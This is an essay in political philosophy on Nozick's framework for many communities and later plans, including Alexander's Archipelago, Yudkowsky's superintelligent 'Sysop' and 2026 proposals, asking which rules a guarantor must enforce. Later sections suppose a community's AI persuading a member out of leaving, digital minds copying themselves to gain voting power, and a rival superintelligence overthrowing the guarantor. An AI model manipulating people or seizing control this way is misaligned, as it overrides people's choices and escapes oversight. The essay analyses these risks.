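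Most Amish children join the church when they are old enough to decide. Their parents can cite this as evidence that the children are content, while Okin's supporters can reply that children unprepared for any other life would probably join too. The number who stay doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing similar communities that give their children different amounts of schooling would be more informative, though families who choose more schooling may differ in other ways too.

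Kukathas's side has a fair point that every child grows up under somebody's influence, and that a state school also teaches its pupils what to want. But some upbringings leave a child more able to change her mind than others. A girl who can read, count and speak the language of the next town can go back to a farm more easily than a girl with none of these skills can leave one. That seems a good reason to require that children learn at least these skills, whether or not life in the town is better.

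### What if nobody will take the person in?

Nozick lets people enter a community only "if they are admitted". He needs this condition because a group that had to accept everyone couldn't keep the character its members wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* accordingly treats the right to exclude separately from the right to exit. But if every community may exclude Ann, they might all do so without wronging her. She would then have the right to leave her village but nowhere to go.

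The people most likely to be in this position are those who cost a community more than they contribute. Suppose Cal is seventy and ill, and caring for him costs 5 a year more than anything he can do for his neighbours is worth. Communities won't compete for him as they would for a young doctor. The same may be true of people with a criminal record and people expelled from their last community. Among nations, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and return to his own, but no general right to settle in another.

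Kukathas observes that the right of exit depends on the group a person wants to leave, the society she wishes to enter, and her own role and status. In his archipelago, someone who leaves a community can count on a wider society outside it. A Hutterite who leaves his colony can rent a room in Winnipeg. Nozick's framework might have no such outside society if communities together owned all the land and each admitted only people it liked.

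The guarantor could require every community to admit a certain number of outsiders, but that would destroy the control over membership that makes a convent or a kibbutz possible. It could instead keep some territory open to everybody. This would preserve the character of the other communities, but they would have to pay for the territory, and it might fill with people the others had turned away. It would still be worth having, because even someone who never goes there has more bargaining power in her own community if its leaders know that she could.

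Money would help some people who can't find a community that will take them. Quigley, in *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism*, proposes that the United States give its towns more power and make it easier for people to move between them, for example by replacing some services with cash they can take with them. Quigley argues that towns would then have to govern competently or lose residents. He leaves redistribution mainly to the national government because wealthy people could avoid local redistribution by moving to towns with lower taxes. This is a much larger role than Nozick allows his central authority, but if Cal brought 6 a year with him, a community that had turned him away might welcome him.

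### From thin to thick exit rules

The possible rules range from a bare ban on force to a guarantee of somewhere to live. In the table below, each rule adds to the ones above it, except that the second replaces the enforcement of contracts to stay.

| What the guarantor enforces | What it costs communities |
|---|---|
| Nobody may hold a member by force, unless he has agreed to stay. | They lose only captives who never consented. This is the rule in Nozick's theory of rights. |
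| Anyone may leave at any time, whatever he has signed, though he may owe money for a broken promise. | They can't offer irrevocable vows, and a member they rely on may go. Kukathas's inalienable right belongs here. |
| Debts may not exceed what a person can repay, and the guarantor returns fugitives only for acts such as violence and theft. | They recover less of what they spend on training and can't punish heretics who prefer to leave. |
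| A leaver receives a grant or a share of the common property. | They must keep money aside or sell assets, and their most productive members have less reason to stay. |
| Every child learns about other ways of life and acquires the skills to live in at least some of them. | They lose some control over upbringing and probably some of the next generation. |
| Everyone has somewhere to go and the means to get there. | They pay taxes for other people's moves and for a place open to those whom nobody else admits. |

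These burdens fall unevenly. A town of shopkeepers who own their houses and send their children to ordinary schools would have to change very little under the first five rules, while a Hutterite colony would have to change its property arrangements, its schools and perhaps its vows. The more the exit rule requires, the more the framework favours communities that already resemble the society outside them. A guarantor that wants to keep the colony possible therefore has a reason to stop well short of the last row, even though the further requirements could help a girl who grows up there and wants to leave.

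## What rules do later plans for many communities contain?

In some later plans, the guarantor does much more for people who want to leave than Nozick proposed. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, described one such plan in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines that a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony has a charter and its own form of government, which can be anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. A common government called UniGov enforces some rules on every colony.

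Alexander designed his plan to solve a problem with the common liberal view that a government may stop people from harming others but should otherwise leave them alone. If only violence and theft count as harm, the government can't restrict tobacco advertising, even though some people will get cancer because of it. But if indirect harms count too, people can find one in almost anything they dislike. One person wants to ban gay marriage because he thinks it will spread disease, while another wants to ban religious schools because their pupils might grow up to commit hate crimes. Alexander thinks these arguments never end. Religious toleration worked because Catholics and Protestants could live in peace without first settling who was right, and he wants to extend that arrangement to whole ways of life, so that people who think tobacco advertising is harmful can live in a colony that bans it.

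This deals with harm inside each colony. But colonies can also harm one another, and UniGov has to decide which of those harms to prevent.

### UniGov's duties

The wizard begins by banning war between colonies. He could destroy aggressors himself, but he thinks it more natural for the colonies to form a government, so each contributes to an army whose only job is to stop invasions. Alexander considers the benefit obvious, but he doesn't say what happens to a colony of pacifists that refuses to contribute.

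UniGov also deals with spillovers, the effects of one colony's conduct on people elsewhere who did not agree to it. If some colonies' carbon emissions threaten to destroy others by warming the climate, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the army if they refuse. The reason is much the same as for war, since people can't live as they choose on an island that has been conquered or flooded. But an invasion has an identifiable invader, whereas a thousand islands that each burn a little coal may together flood a neighbour that none of them would have harmed alone. UniGov would need a rule for dividing the reductions among them, and Alexander doesn't give one.

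UniGov must also prevent what Alexander calls memetic contamination, which means exposing a colony to ideas or media that it doesn't want. If a colony wants to avoid films that objectify women, no other colony may broadcast them there. If a colony has chosen to live without modern technology, nobody may import televisions. This rule comes from the same worry as the tobacco example. Alexander recalls that when he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always took at least one even though he was free to refuse.

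The rule lets the colony control what information reaches its members, some of whom may disagree with its choices. Ann might like to read foreign newspapers, but if her colony keeps them out, she may never learn of the place where she would rather live. Nozick also lets a community censor what its members read, provided they have agreed to it. Alexander goes further, because his guarantor helps the censors by stopping outsiders from reaching the members.

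Alexander thinks UniGov's most important task concerns children. Suppose some conservative Christians found a colony and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. At the very least, she must be able to go to a nearby UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another colony. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". This is presumably a joke about how seriously UniGov takes the offence. An actual rule like this would be terrible, because it would also punish other children in the city who wanted to leave.

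A ticket is little use to a child who is too young to know she can leave, or who has learned to see leaving as betraying her parents. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. A UniGov representative also teaches every child a compulsory class about the other colonies, which includes a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains how to find the person who can arrange for her to leave. This answers much of Okin's complaint that a right to leave does little for girls whose upbringing has made them unable to use it.

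The class is also a large exception to the rule against unwanted ideas. Parents who left the secular world to escape its influence may see UniGov's unbrainwashed view as that same influence. Alexander admits that he has no perfect solution. He also doesn't say what the laws on child-rearing contain. A law against beating children would leave most colonies unchanged, but a law against teaching children that unbelievers go to hell would abolish some colonies.

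The list of colonies that children learn about always begins with the capital and ends with the offer of a ship for those who can gather enough people to found a new colony. UniGov runs the capital as an inoffensive place for people who don't want to live anywhere in particular. The capital has to admit anyone, so Cal, who is seventy and ill and whom no community wants, would at least have somewhere to go, though Alexander doesn't say who would pay for his care there.

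The last duty concerns people who move to avoid taxes. Suppose schooling a child costs a town 100,000, and every adult pays 2,500 a year in school tax for forty years, which is enough for one child each. A couple who arrive with two children and stay only for the children's twelve years of school will pay 60,000 and receive schooling worth 200,000. If many families do this, the town can't keep its schools. Towns can refuse to admit people who are obviously taking advantage of them, but they can't stop anyone from leaving. Alexander suggests that UniGov charge such people extra tax in their new community and pass it on to the town they left.

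He notices that this might make the lesbian daughter subsidize the colony that oppressed her, and suggests sending the extra tax to UniGov instead. That would still discourage people from moving for the schools, but the town would no longer get its money back. It is also hard to tell who has moved "maliciously". A family that leaves when the children finish school may have planned to all along, or it may have lost its faith. If UniGov charges everyone who leaves, leaving becomes expensive again, which defeats much of the purpose of the free ticket.

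Alexander says that UniGov "does very very little" and calls it a perfect night-watchman state, apart from its rules about children and taxes. Those exceptions are substantial, and he could have added the rules about carbon and unwanted media. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a later essay that builds on his, shrinks UniGov further, describing its mandate as ensuring that every society respects the right of exit. A world government with only that duty might be attractive, but it could not stop one island from flooding another.

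### Where Archipelago came from, and objections to it

Alexander says that Nozick once proposed a similar idea as a libertarian utopia, but Alexander seems to have arrived at it independently. In a variant of the essay that an anonymous user uploaded to a text-comparison site, he says he invented Archipelago for an online role-playing game without knowing about Nozick's meta-utopia or Patchwork, a plan by the blogger Mencius Moldbug. He calls all three the same utopia, which a libertarian, a conservative and a liberal each saw as the culmination of their own principles. He doesn't say whether Patchwork has a common enforcer, so the similarity may not extend to the guarantor.

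About two dozen people played the game, founding societies that ranged from liberal democracies to a tribe of cannibals. Alexander gave himself absolute power, and the players elected a figurehead. The game faded after a year or so, mostly because several important players left, but he admits he also tried to shape its history more than some players liked.

Alexander's main doubt about Archipelago is that people may not use their exit rights. Americans can move to Canada, which is rich, largely English-speaking and governed in a way that many of them say they prefer, yet hardly any do. Moving between the fifty states is even easier, but few people do it for political reasons, and competition for residents doesn't seem to have made the states adopt similar policies. People stay because they have houses, jobs, friends and families where they are. Alexander thinks that those who can leave their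 countries are mostly the very rich and refugees with nothing to lose.

This matters because Alexander also relies on exit to restrain oppressors. He argues that factory owners would have to tolerate unions if their workers could easily move to a communally owned factory down the road. But suppose an owner with a hundred workers saves 50,000 a year by refusing to deal with a union, and loses 5,000 for every worker who leaves. The owner will give in only if he expects more than ten workers to leave. If people are as rooted as Alexander says, he may safely expect only three to do so.

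A defender of Archipelago can reply that American states are much more alike than its colonies would be. Someone who wouldn't move to save a little tax might well move to escape a theocracy. Alexander mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America, the black Americans who left the South, and the gay people who have moved to more tolerant cities. These examples show that many people leave when conditions are bad enough, which suggests that exit protects people better against severe oppression than against the ordinary faults of a government.

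Free association may also lead to segregation. Alexander accepts that white separatists could have their own colonies. He argues that segregation in the American South was different, because white people controlled the government and took what they wanted from black communities. Archipelago would protect each community from the others, and it could add reparations, taxes on richer communities to help poorer ones, and a strong central government. He claims that any black person in the segregated South would have accepted this arrangement. That is too confident, since many of them campaigned for integrated schools, which a fairer separation would not have given them. His reply also gives UniGov the power to redistribute wealth between communities, which goes well beyond the duties of a night watchman.

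Alexander concedes that Archipelago isn't practical, because there is no large supply of empty land. He treats it as a pure case to compare our own society with, and thinks we should move somewhat closer to it. For example, a Canadian province was trying to deny accreditation to a conservative Christian law school that forbade its students premarital sex. Alexander thinks the province should have let the school operate, since people who disliked its rules could choose from dozens of others.

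We can learn about our world from a simplified model, even one with a wizard in it, if it leaves out only what doesn't matter for the question. Empty land matters here, because colonists who sail to a new island have little effect on the people they leave behind. The law school's graduates, however, would practise among everyone else, and accreditation is about whether they may do so. The comparison works better for a monastery, or for the online communities in which Alexander thinks people can already choose much of their company.

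The website Meaningness, which is sympathetic to Archipelago, names universalism as the main ideological obstacle to it. Universalists believe that what is meaningful must be the same for everyone, and those who want to act on this politically are much like Nozick's imperialists. According to Meaningness, politics may move closer to Archipelago as power passes from the baby boomers to Generation X, who are less inclined to impose one vision on everybody. This is a hopeful guess, and it gives no reason to expect later generations to share Generation X's tolerance.

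Alexander also does not explain who runs UniGov or how its subjects could remove a bad government. He says only that in his fantasy most people are happy to pay UniGov's taxes and proud to belong to the Archipelago.

### A superintelligence as guarantor

Thirteen years before Alexander's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered a guarantor with far more power than UniGov. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), he predicts that a superintelligence with good values would probably set itself up as a kind of operating system for the Solar System. He calls this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operators who run computer networks.

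Yudkowsky starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in many independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complains that Egan never explains why. He argues that one aggressor is enough to start a war. If each polis grew up around its own superintelligence, most of these AIs might be good, but sooner or later somebody would produce one that attacked everyone else.

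If each new AI independently has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that the first hundred include no aggressor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For the first five hundred, it is less than 1 per cent. The argument assumes that the existing AIs can't stop a new aggressor. If they could stop one by acting together, they would be a federation enforcing a common rule. The argument therefore supports having some guarantor more strongly than it supports having a single one.

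Yudkowsky thinks it would be even worse if defence were stronger than attack, so that every polis was impregnable. The rulers of a polis could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. He calls this a hell polis. So he has an argument for a guarantor in either case, to protect polises from one another if attack is stronger, or to protect the people inside them from their rulers if defence is stronger. In the second case, the guarantor would have to be in place before the polises became impregnable.

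The Sysop's first rule is therefore that nobody may attack anyone else. Yudkowsky suggests that it could usually enforce this without being noticed. You could do whatever you liked with the matter you controlled, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your neighbour's house, the command wouldn't work. The Sysop would make such crimes impossible, rather than deterring them or responding afterwards as police do.

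The Sysop would also stop people from creating conscious beings and abusing them. This rule would apply everywhere, even on Earth if it became a refuge for people who wanted to remain biological. Yudkowsky expects the Sysop would keep a presence there, unobtrusive if possible, to make sure nobody started a hell polis or even built "a tormentable AI on their home computer". Victims wouldn't have to ask for this protection. Nozick's right to leave would be little use to a victim created by her own community, because she might never have heard of anywhere else and couldn't leave a computer that her torturer controlled.

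Yudkowsky also expects the Sysop to enforce rules about property. It would offer every living person, regardless of wealth, the choice of becoming a digital mind with a six-billionth share of the Solar System (there were about six billion people when he wrote) or staying behind on Earth. The Sysop would track ownership from then on. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to give the newcomer at least a minimum living space, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories indefinitely.

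Yudkowsky needs this rule because digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. If the Sysop redivided everything equally each time somebody came into existence, Ben could keep doubling the number of his copies. After 33 doublings there would be 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, of them, and they would own more than half of the Solar System. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben's copies have to live on Ben's original share, so he can't make more than it will support. New citizens in Yudkowsky's plan have a right to an inheritance, whereas children in Alexander's Archipelago have a right to lessons.

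An equal first division is simple but not obviously neutral, since a person who wants a cottage and a few friends gets as much as someone who wants to build minds the size of planets. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of ideas about life after advanced AI, describes an alternative called stratified utopia. Many ordinary values concern what is near, such as families and sacred places, while others, such as a wish to create as much happiness as possible, can be pursued just as well in distant galaxies. According to the survey, dividing the universe into shells around the Earth might therefore give both sides about 99 per cent of what they want. This bargain covers who gets what and where, but someone would still need to stop those who hold the outer shells from taking the inner ones.

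Yudkowsky allows that many communities might exist on top of the Sysop, each with its own virtual operating system, though he doubts this because it doesn't seem strange enough for a real future. With such communities, his plan would closely resemble Nozick's framework. But in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, an email from March 2001, he presents the Sysop Scenario as his prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would choose, given his own view of the facts, rather than as a constitution for somebody to write into the AI. If there were no danger from aggressors or hell polises, he would expect the superintelligence never to become a Sysop.

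The email answers Jim Fehlinger, who had asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong in some unforeseen way after a very long time. Yudkowsky replies that if circumstances made the scenario unworkable, the AI would abandon it and people could leave. He says torture might then return to the universe, but the alternative would be extinction. Fehlinger had also asked whether a person could split off his own universe and leave the Sysop for good, whether he could take a friend, and whether everybody could decide to leave together. The reply doesn't answer these questions. The reason for having a Sysop seems to rule out a general right to leave it, because anyone who left could found a hell polis outside.

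*Re: The Politics of Dancing*, another email in the same archive, suggests that it may not matter that an AI enforces the rules, because a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as a law of physics. If people found that they couldn't hurt anyone without that person's consent, they would hardly care whether a Sysop prevented it or someone had altered physics. This is plausible for a rule like "no lasers aimed at houses", but the rule about hurting people needs interpretation. Ben may consent to a boxing match and change his mind in the third round, or Ann may hurt her parents by leaving home. A Sysop, unlike a law of physics, would have to decide whether these cases count, and people will care how it decides.

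### Proposals from 2026

Recent writers have said more about the aims of a society with superintelligence than about the rules somebody would enforce in it. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill (2026) argues that we should aim for "viatopia", a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future even though nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares us to travellers lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground before deciding where to go.

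MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, defines a viatopia by expected value. He assigns a value of 100 to a best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society is a viatopia if its prospects are worth at least 50 on average. A society with a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of 0 would count, but one with the chances reversed would not.

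MacAskill suggests that such a society would need material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. None of these is a rule for a guarantor. A society might avoid war through a treaty between equals, an army like UniGov's, or a Sysop, and MacAskill doesn't choose among them in his provisional list.

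MacAskill says in a footnote that Nozick's meta-utopia could be interpreted as a proposal for viatopia. He says that Alexander's Archipelago is similar, as is the "morally exploratory world" in his own book *What We Owe The Future*. The central idea of his version is that the best societies will win out over time because individuals choose freely among them. This is close to Nozick's filter device, except that MacAskill wants it to find what is best overall. But people choosing a community may consider only how they would live there, and not how it treats its animals.

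When MacAskill posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers asked why we should be better at describing a viatopia than we have been at describing utopias. The essay contains a partial answer, which is that a teenager can know an education will be useful without knowing what career he wants. Mathers also pointed out that the essay does not cover concentrations of power or wealth. This omission is serious because most of the other items on the list would be of little use if one person could take control and cancel them. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that better arguments would win when people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy at all.

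A commenter called Simon proposed something closer to a list of rules. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating the market, tax activities that harm outsiders by an amount equal to the harm, and leave the rest to markets. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that an efficient market may still leave most people in misery, because efficiency means only that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and terrible for eight billion can be efficient. In economic theory, markets can reach the best outcome after the right transfer of wealth, but Ord thinks the transfer often accounts for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, so his list needs a third rule to cover it, and people would probably disagree about that rule the most.

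Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, builds directly on Nozick and on UniGov. He thinks Nozick's idea is arguably the closest thing to a consensus about the future among writers on AI alignment, effective altruism and related subjects. He worries that powerful AI might destroy a world of many cultures in one of two opposite ways. One culture could replace all the others, for example through propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. Or every community could shut out foreign ideas and travellers so effectively that nobody could get in or out.

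In a section he contributed to the article, Aaron Aggarwal explains that protection against one danger can bring on the other. A border that keeps out a hostile ideology also stops Ann from leaving and from learning what she is missing. Alexander's rule about unwanted media would face this problem if AI made perfect enforcement possible. Aggarwal thinks a world that avoids both dangers is possible only if communities can make their defences selective, and he leaves open whether they can.

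Ramsahoye's list includes freedom to leave and enter communities, and some way for dissatisfied groups to found new ones. It also requires that expansionist cultures be contained and that technology make it easier to resist hostile ideas than to spread them. AI representatives would speak for each culture in a kind of parliament. If a regime traps its members, the global government may have to intervene by targeted, non-violent means.

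Some of this departs a long way from Nozick, who lets communities choose their members. Ramsahoye doesn't say what would limit freedom of entry. His rule about expansionist cultures is more troubling. Nozick's framework allows missionaries, but Ramsahoye wants to contain cultures with strong universalist tendencies, and he says it may be necessary to exclude or even eliminate them if hostile ideas prove easier to spread than to resist. A guarantor with that power would have to judge which religions were too persuasive. It's hard to see how this fits with Ramsahoye's preference for voluntary cooperation.

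The survey that describes stratified utopia gives a shorter list of rules for what it calls liberal pluralist futures. No group, person or AI may impose its values on others, even if a superintelligence is sure it has found the correct values, and exit rights enforce this. The survey points out that exit rights themselves need an enforcer that can overrule any community that traps its members, and that nobody can leave this enforcer's reach. It also notes that someone could design digital minds never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going. To prevent this, the guarantor would have to control which kinds of mind people may create. Nozick met the same problem with his imagined people.

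*Liberalism Forever*, an essay LawAI published in August 2026, by contrast opposes any radical change to institutions. It compares those who now call for one to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialization and wrongly concluded that capitalism had to be abolished. Property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government helped to produce industrial growth and steered the early industrial nations away from the worst outcomes. If the same institutions can handle AI, we may not need a new guarantor. But the comparison rests on one historical transition, in which employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers, and it would be less reassuring if AI could replace both.

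### The plans compared

Alexander, MacAskill and Ramsahoye all name Nozick. Yudkowsky's Sysop and the survey's liberal pluralist futures resemble Nozick's framework, though Yudkowsky takes his communities from Egan. A dash in the table means that the plan, as described above, has no definite rule on the subject.

| Plan | Attack and coercion | Leaving | Children and new minds | Spillovers | Property and taxes |
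|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | No community may invade another. | Anyone may leave, unless he has contracted to stay. | Children must learn about the alternatives. | The guarantor settles disputes that communities can't. | No community may seize another's assets. |
| Alexander's Archipelago | A joint army stops invasions. | UniGov provides free transport, an open capital and ships for new colonies. | UniGov teaches a compulsory class and enforces laws on child-rearing. | UniGov stops dangerous emissions and unwanted media. | Colonies fund the army, and some leavers pay extra tax. |
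| Yudkowsky's Sysop | The AI makes attacks impossible, inside communities as well as between them. | The ban on coercion implies a right to leave a community, but not the Sysop. | Nobody may create minds to abuse them, and each new citizen gets a minimum share. | – | Everyone alive at the start gets an equal share. |
| MacAskill's viatopia | Avoiding war is an aim, with no enforcer named. | – | – | A very low risk of catastrophe is an aim. | Abundance is an aim. |
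| Ramsahoye's meta-utopia | The guarantor contains expansionist cultures. | People may leave and enter, and groups may found new communities. | – | Technology must favour defence against hostile ideas. | – |
| Liberal pluralism in the survey | Nobody may impose values on others. | An enforcer that nobody can leave protects exit rights. | The guarantor may have to limit which minds people create. | – | – |

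## Why does the list of rules grow, and what could stop it?

Alexander wanted UniGov to do very little, and Yudkowsky thought people would hardly notice the Sysop. Yet both gave their guarantors rules that Nozick's chapter lacks, such as laws on child-rearing and a ban on creating minds to abuse them. They added these rules because a shorter list would have allowed things they couldn't accept.

A list of rules can grow in three ways. The guarantor may have to spell out an existing rule. It may need supporting measures, such as inspections, courts and taxes, to enforce the rule. Or people may gain a new power that lets them get round the rule without breaking it. Careful drafting may limit the added detail, and cheaper enforcement may make some supporting measures unnecessary. But the guarantor can't write rules in advance for powers that nobody has foreseen.

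### Spelling out a rule and making it work

Suppose the list contains only the rule that anyone may leave a community. One village asks its members to give notice so that it can replace them. The guarantor has to set a limit, because a month seems reasonable but ten years doesn't. Another village lets people leave whenever they like, but the elders keep everyone's identity papers in a safe, so the guarantor has to rule on that too. After a few hundred rulings like these, the rule fills a book, although its aim hasn't changed.

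The guarantor needs judges to make the rulings and some way for an unhappy member to reach them. It also needs officers to carry out the judgments, taxes to pay the officers, and assessors to work out how much tax is owed. People who think an assessment is wrong will want a court to hear their case.

Some of the rules that support the right to leave are themselves rights. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which is about government after the nation state, holds that people can't give up their knowledge of other communities, because without it their right to leave is worth little. It also says they must be able to sample life elsewhere, mostly unfiltered, and can't forfeit basic education or the right to know what their own government is doing. One right has become four or five, and each needs defining. For example, someone has to decide how much education counts as basic.

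Nozick's framework needs fewer supporting rules because its right to leave is weaker, and the guarantor has to do less to make a weaker rule effective. Nozick would let a person sell himself into slavery, whereas *Farewell to Westphalia* requires that everyone always remain able to leave.

### Traps without guards

Bader explains why an argument for removing guards also supports further duties for the guarantor. If a community isn't a utopia when guards stop its members from leaving, it also isn't one when they stay because moving is expensive, they fail to coordinate, they hold false beliefs or they lack the willpower to go.

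Each of these traps suggests a new duty for the guarantor. It could subsidize moves, as some of the thicker exit rules require. Coordination failures are less obvious. Suppose sixty people each get 10 a year in their present village and would each get 14 in a new one if at least forty of them moved. If fewer moved, the new village would fail and those who went would each get 4. Nobody wants to go first, so all sixty may stay forever. The guarantor could organize the move, or it could only enforce a contract in which each person promises to go if thirty-nine others do.

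If Ann would love to join a commune but wrongly expects it to collapse within a year, she will stay where she is. The guarantor might publish figures on how long communes survive, or check founders' claims about them.

Correcting for weakness of will could lead to more alarming interventions. Suppose Ben resolves every New Year to leave his village but never does. The guarantor could remind him of his resolution, or it could force him to leave. Bader notes that the argument from utopia does not rule out forcing people to do what they would have chosen if their wills had been stronger. Although the argument began by removing guards, it could therefore end up allowing them to take people from their homes.

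We could try to stop the argument earlier by distinguishing guards, who wrong people, from high fares, which don't. That distinction is plausible, but it relies on Nozick's theory of rights. We could also say, as Bader allows, that some of these duties would cost more than they are worth. But suppose a subsidy costs a hundred taxpayers 1 each and lets Ben make a move that is worth 60 to him. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much Ben's preferences count against theirs. Bader points out that the argument provides no such weights unless we add moral premises, so it gives the guarantor reasons to take on more duties but no way to determine when to stop.

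### New ways round old rules

In the footnote where he proposes a genetic supermarket, Nozick discusses a new power that might call for a new rule, the ability of parents to choose their children's sex. Each choice might be harmless, but together they could leave a generation with far more boys than girls, or the reverse. A government could require clinics to pair each couple who want a boy with a couple who want a girl before helping either. If too many couples wanted boys, they would pay others to ask for girls.

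Nozick thinks a balanced sex ratio would be harder to keep in a purely libertarian system. Parents might subscribe to a service that told them which sex was in short supply, or a charity might pay bonuses to maintain the ratio. Otherwise the ratio would change and people would develop new kinds of family. So a new power doesn't always need a new rule, because sometimes people can adapt to the results. But we can rely on this less when the power could destroy the conditions people need in order to adapt.

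**Persuasion.** Suppose Ann tells a friend she is thinking of leaving her community. The community's AI has read everything she has written since she was six. It talks to her every evening and tells her nothing false, and within a month she no longer wants to go. The right to leave protects people who want to leave, and the ban on fraud covers lies, so the community has broken neither rule.

The right to sample other communities would at least let Ann hear from someone else. But outsiders may have persuasive AIs of their own, and she might only exchange one persuader for another. Under a more direct rule, anyone who asked to leave would get two weeks without contact with the community's AI. Nozick rejects waiting periods for people who want to join a community, though this one would protect a choice that Ann had already made. The rule would not help members whose doubts the AI noticed before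 they did. A wider ban on talking people out of leaving would apply to the AI, but it would also apply to an aunt who knows Ann well and persuades her to stay.

A community could also create members designed to want to stay. They would have the same right to leave as everyone else but would never use it. Nozick could keep adding provisos to his ban on designing people's wants, but a guarantor can't start over once such members exist.

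*Artificial Persons* (2026) suggests a better basis for such a rule than a list of forbidden wants. It argues that an AI without feelings could still be a person in Rawls's political sense, which includes being able to form and revise a view of what is worth pursuing. One objection is that an AI's values aren't its own because they come from training. The reply is that upbringing and education shape human values too. We still regard people as autonomous, presumably in part because they can revise what they grew up believing, and there is no reason to think an AI would be less able to do this.

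The guarantor could avoid deciding which aims are servile by forbidding anyone to create a mind that can't revise its aims. But a maker could comply by designing a servant that can revise its aims but hardly ever will. The guarantor would then have to specify how easily a mind must be able to revise its aims, and we have no such standard even for human children.

*Artificial Persons* also raises a problem for correcting the mistake afterwards. It says it is paternalistic to tell an agent that its chosen goods can't be good for it, merely because it has no feelings. A made servant might make the same complaint if the guarantor tried to free it from its love of serving. So it seems better to restrict what makers may do than to alter the minds they have already made.

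### When members can copy themselves

Many rules rely on counting people. For example, a framework might give everyone an equal vote on its common rules, or an equal share of the income from unowned land. This works tolerably well with humans because a group of them takes decades to double.

Suppose 1,000 digital minds copy themselves once a month, and so do all their copies. After 20 months there are 1,000 × 2²⁰, or about 1.05 billion. If there are 8 billion humans, the digital minds are entitled to about 12 per cent of whatever the framework divides equally. Three months later they number 8.4 billion and are entitled to more than half. Nobody has attacked anyone or stopped anyone from leaving. There is little warning, since the digital minds still make up less than 1 per cent of the population after 16 months.

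The monthly doubling is only an illustration, since copies need computers to run on. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that there could be anywhere from almost no digital minds to billions or more in 2050, and describes its analysis as highly speculative. It concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to keep the number below billions.

Yudkowsky's rule that new citizens must live on their creators' shares deals with land and income, but it is harder to apply to votes. If a billion copies share the original 1,000 votes, each gets about a millionth of a vote, even after it has developed opinions of its own. If each copy gets a full vote, the group that copies itself fastest will govern everybody else. The guarantor could make new minds wait eighteen years for a vote, as human children do, but this would only postpone the problem.

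People will probably disagree about whether copies should count at all. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what proportion of citizens would support various protections for digital minds. The median guess was 50 per cent for basic protection from harm and only 30 per cent for civil rights beyond that. These are guesses about public opinion and don't show what would be just, but they suggest that a rule giving every copy a vote would be hard to pass, at least while only humans could vote.

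*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why it is difficult to decide which rights digital people should have, even for someone who wants to treat them well. Rights to hold property, make contracts and sue could prevent massive injustices, but some rights could also make it easier for digital people to take over, by giving them more legitimate power. A guarantor that wanted to avoid both dangers would have to consider each right separately.

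Copying also creates a way around the right to leave. If Ann is a digital person, her community can let her go and then load the copy of her that it saved yesterday, so someone with all her memories up to yesterday is still there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore suggests a right to leave certain conditions *permanently*, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. A community might get around this by keeping a copy from before Ann first thought of objecting. The safest rule would let her take or delete every copy, but the guarantor would have to search a great many computers to make sure none remained.

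### Weapons and rival guarantors

Nozick's rule against invasion suits a world in which armies take time to gather and others can see them coming. It works less well if a few people can make a weapon that kills millions. Suppose there are 10,000 communities and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using such a weapon in any year. The chance that at least one does so is then about 10 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years. Punishing the attackers afterwards would not save the victims, and the threat of punishment might not deter people who expected to die anyway.

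The obvious new rule would forbid communities to possess the weapon or its ingredients, and the guarantor would have to inspect them for both. The rule restricts people who have harmed nobody. In Part I of his book, Nozick argues that a protective agency owes compensation to outsiders whose risky methods it forbids, so the guarantor may owe these communities something too. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes a similar bargain in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and also helps countries develop nuclear power. The paper adds that powerful countries can ignore the agency. No community could ignore a superintelligent guarantor, but a village inspected by mistake would have less protection from it than a powerful country has from the agency.

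A rival superintelligence would be a different kind of threat, because it might be able to overthrow the guarantor and end the framework. A community that builds one on its own land hasn't invaded anyone, but if the guarantor waits for an invasion, it may be too late to respond. The strictest solution would be to ban building such an AI. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* reports that MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, has proposed a global agency to monitor compliance with a law restricting AI research. A similar agency could enforce the ban within the framework, but the ban would also prevent anyone from building a better guarantor.

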